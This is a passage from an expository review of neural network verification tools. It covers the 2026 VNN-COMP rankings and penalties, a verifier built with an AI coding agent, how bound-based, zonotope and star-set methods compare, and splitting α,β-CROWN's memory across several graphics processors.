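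### The 2026 ranking

A perfect score on the main track would have been 2,400 points, or 100 for each benchmark.

| Tool | Main method | Points | Verified | Falsified | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | a mixture of methods | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
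| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with bounds | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,001 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | star sets | 985 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds only | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | bounds, branch and bound | 650 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
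| nnenum | star sets | 489 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | 451 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | intervals, input splitting | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Penalties for wrong answers changed the ranking. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on safeNLP. It solved 89% of the instances in that benchmark correctly, but the penalties reduced its score there to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. Agate, an early version of a new tool, lost nearly all its points because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

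#### A verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 main-track instances, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and gave no wrong answers. It fell furthest behind on the traffic sign, vision transformer and NN4Sys benchmarks.

Wehbe and Bak's group also develops nnenum, which finished eleventh, so Vibecheck's result reflects their expertise as well as the agent's coding. Past competitions probably helped too, because an agent can test each new version of its code on thousands of published instances. The clean record is encouraging, but the competition doesn't check proofs, so the record can't rule out errors in Vibecheck's code or in code written by people.

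### Changes since 2025

Some benchmarks appear to be the same as in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN found the same numbers of proofs and counterexamples in both years on ACAS Xu, LSNC-ReLU and LinearizeNN. It solved every instance of VGGNet16, safeNLP and the lattice networks in both years, but the numbers of true and false properties changed, so those instances are almost certainly different.

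The winner had no room to improve on the three unchanged benchmarks, but other tools improved. NNV went from solving 110 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances to solving 177, and from 41 of the 60 LinearizeNN instances to all 60. The stability benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, remained much harder for the other tools. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any result on it. A year later, PyRAT and NNV found some counterexamples but still could not prove any instances.

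PyRAT also improved on two benchmarks that probably changed little. It went from 40 to 163 proofs on NN4Sys and from 9 to 39 on SAT ReLU. Part of the improvement may come from hardware, since PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026. Its developers now claim protection against rounding errors only when it runs on an ordinary processor, so its 2026 proofs may carry a weaker guarantee.

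The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses a new set of images each year. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of its 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026, a larger difference than random selection of images would usually produce. On TinyImageNet, the number solved rose only from 175 to 177.

Some tools did worse in 2026 than in 2025. For example, nnenum solved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 instances in 2025 without a graphics processor, but none in 2026. The 2025 result shows that its star-set method can work on a network of this size, so the software or the new instances are more likely than the method to have caused the later failure.

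In the 2025 results for CIFAR-100, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must have been wrong. NNV still took first place on the benchmark under one of the two sets of scoring rules. Kaulen and colleagues explain that NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The 2026 version still includes this method, so some of NNV's recent "proofs" may be only probabilistic.

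### How the methods respond to different specifications

The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN and Bright work well when a property, such as stability, needs many splits but each piece is easy to bound, because a GPU can handle thousands of pieces at once. They work less well when the bounds stay loose after many splits, as often happens with attention.

PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which carry a set of possible values forwards through the network. A standard zonotope encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. For the network h from the first section, this gives an upper bound of 1.375, while trained slopes give 1.125, so a zonotope could not prove "h is at most 1.2" without a split. But a single zonotope pass describes all the outputs together, which helps when a specification compares several outputs or runs, or when the output feeds into a machine's next state.

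NNV, n2v and nnenum use star sets, which add linear constraints to this kind of description. Splitting a set in two at each unstable ReLU keeps the result exact. For h, this produces three pieces and the true maximum of 1. But every unstable neuron can double the number of sets, so the method suits properties with few inputs or small regions, such as those of ACAS Xu. On CIFAR-100, n2v found 32 of the 33 known counterexamples but did not prove that any property holds.

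NeuralSAT's conflict-driven clause learning helps most when the same impossible combination of neuron states would otherwise recur across many branches, as in networks built from logical formulas. Marabou uses a related approach based on the simplex method, with rules that deduce the states of some neurons from those of others.

Exact optimisation, the mixed-integer approach of Tjeng and colleagues, slows down as the number of unstable neurons grows. But it can compute the size of the margin, whereas most tools stop after determining whether the margin is positive.

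These categories overlap. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks, and Bright can use one for difficult subproblems. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, exact optimisation and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

### Complementary strengths

A ranking doesn't show whether a weaker tool can solve problems that a stronger one can't. To find out, König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per network and a limit of one hour each. König used the default settings, as an ordinary user might. The verifier versions date from around the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so the numbers are out of date.

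The next table covers the five tools that ran without a graphics processor, on ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012. "Only" means none of the other four tools solved the instance.

| Tool | Digits: solved (of 2,500) | Digits: only this tool | Photographs: solved (of 2,500) | Photographs: only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
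| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |

On the digits, even the weakest tool solved 23 instances that the others couldn't, but combining tools helped only slightly. VeriNet and nnenum, each given half the time, together solved 1,817 digit instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone. The gain was larger on the photographs, where Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 instances, 48 more than Neurify alone.

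Changing the specification also changed which tool was most useful. Marabou did poorly on digits at small radii but matched or beat most of the other four tools at large ones. Across nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved 784 digit instances that no other tool solved. VeriNet solved 411 such instances, although it solved far more than Marabou in total. On the photographs, the radius had little effect on how the tools compared.

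Results also differed among the tools that use graphics processors. An early version of α,β-CROWN solved the most digit instances, 2,247 of 2,500, but at least one of the other two tools also solved each of those. On the photographs it solved 1,828 instances, while BaDNB solved 2,332. About 96% of the solved photograph instances were counterexamples, so that comparison shows little about the tools' ability to prove properties. Many failures also came from software errors or unsupported networks, which developers usually fix before a competition.

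In König's comparison, graphics processors cost about 47 times as much to rent as CPUs. König found that they were often the better value even after cutting their time limits by that factor. Of the digit instances that only one tool could solve, Marabou still solved the most.

If no tool is best for every specification, users could run several at once, or try to predict which one suits each instance. They could also adjust the settings of a single tool. The developers' settings for ACAS Xu, for example, favour many quick bounds over fewer tight ones, which could be wrong for an image classifier. König notes, though, that most verifiers have dozens of settings. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Holger Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically.

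### Using several graphics processors

A verifier can run out of memory and stop before its time limit. To divide α,β-CROWN's work between two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large AI models.

In tensor parallelism, each processor computes half of every layer. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But inside deeper networks, the method had to use interval bounds, which made the final bounds looser.

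The other method, called fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half of the weights, collects the other half of a layer's weights just before using them, and deletes that half afterwards. The bounds stay the same. For networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by 34% to 39% when the tool computed bounds without splitting. Each additional processor would save less memory, because every processor still holds a full copy of the coefficients for the linear bounds.

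Once the verifier starts splitting the problem into subproblems, the network's weights are no longer the main use of memory. α,β-CROWN stores a separate set of ReLU slopes for every subproblem and every output condition it checks. On a six-layer digit network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights among processors therefore saved no memory, and coordinating the processors added about four megabytes. For the larger CIFAR-100 network, the slopes took more than 4 gigabytes and the weights about 95 megabytes. The specification can therefore affect memory use more than network size does, because it influences how many conditions and subproblems the tool handles.

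Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes next and giving each processor a different part of the search. Sharing the search could save time as well as memory, but the benefit would be limited for the hardest properties. If each further round of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, doubling the number of processors allows only one more round.
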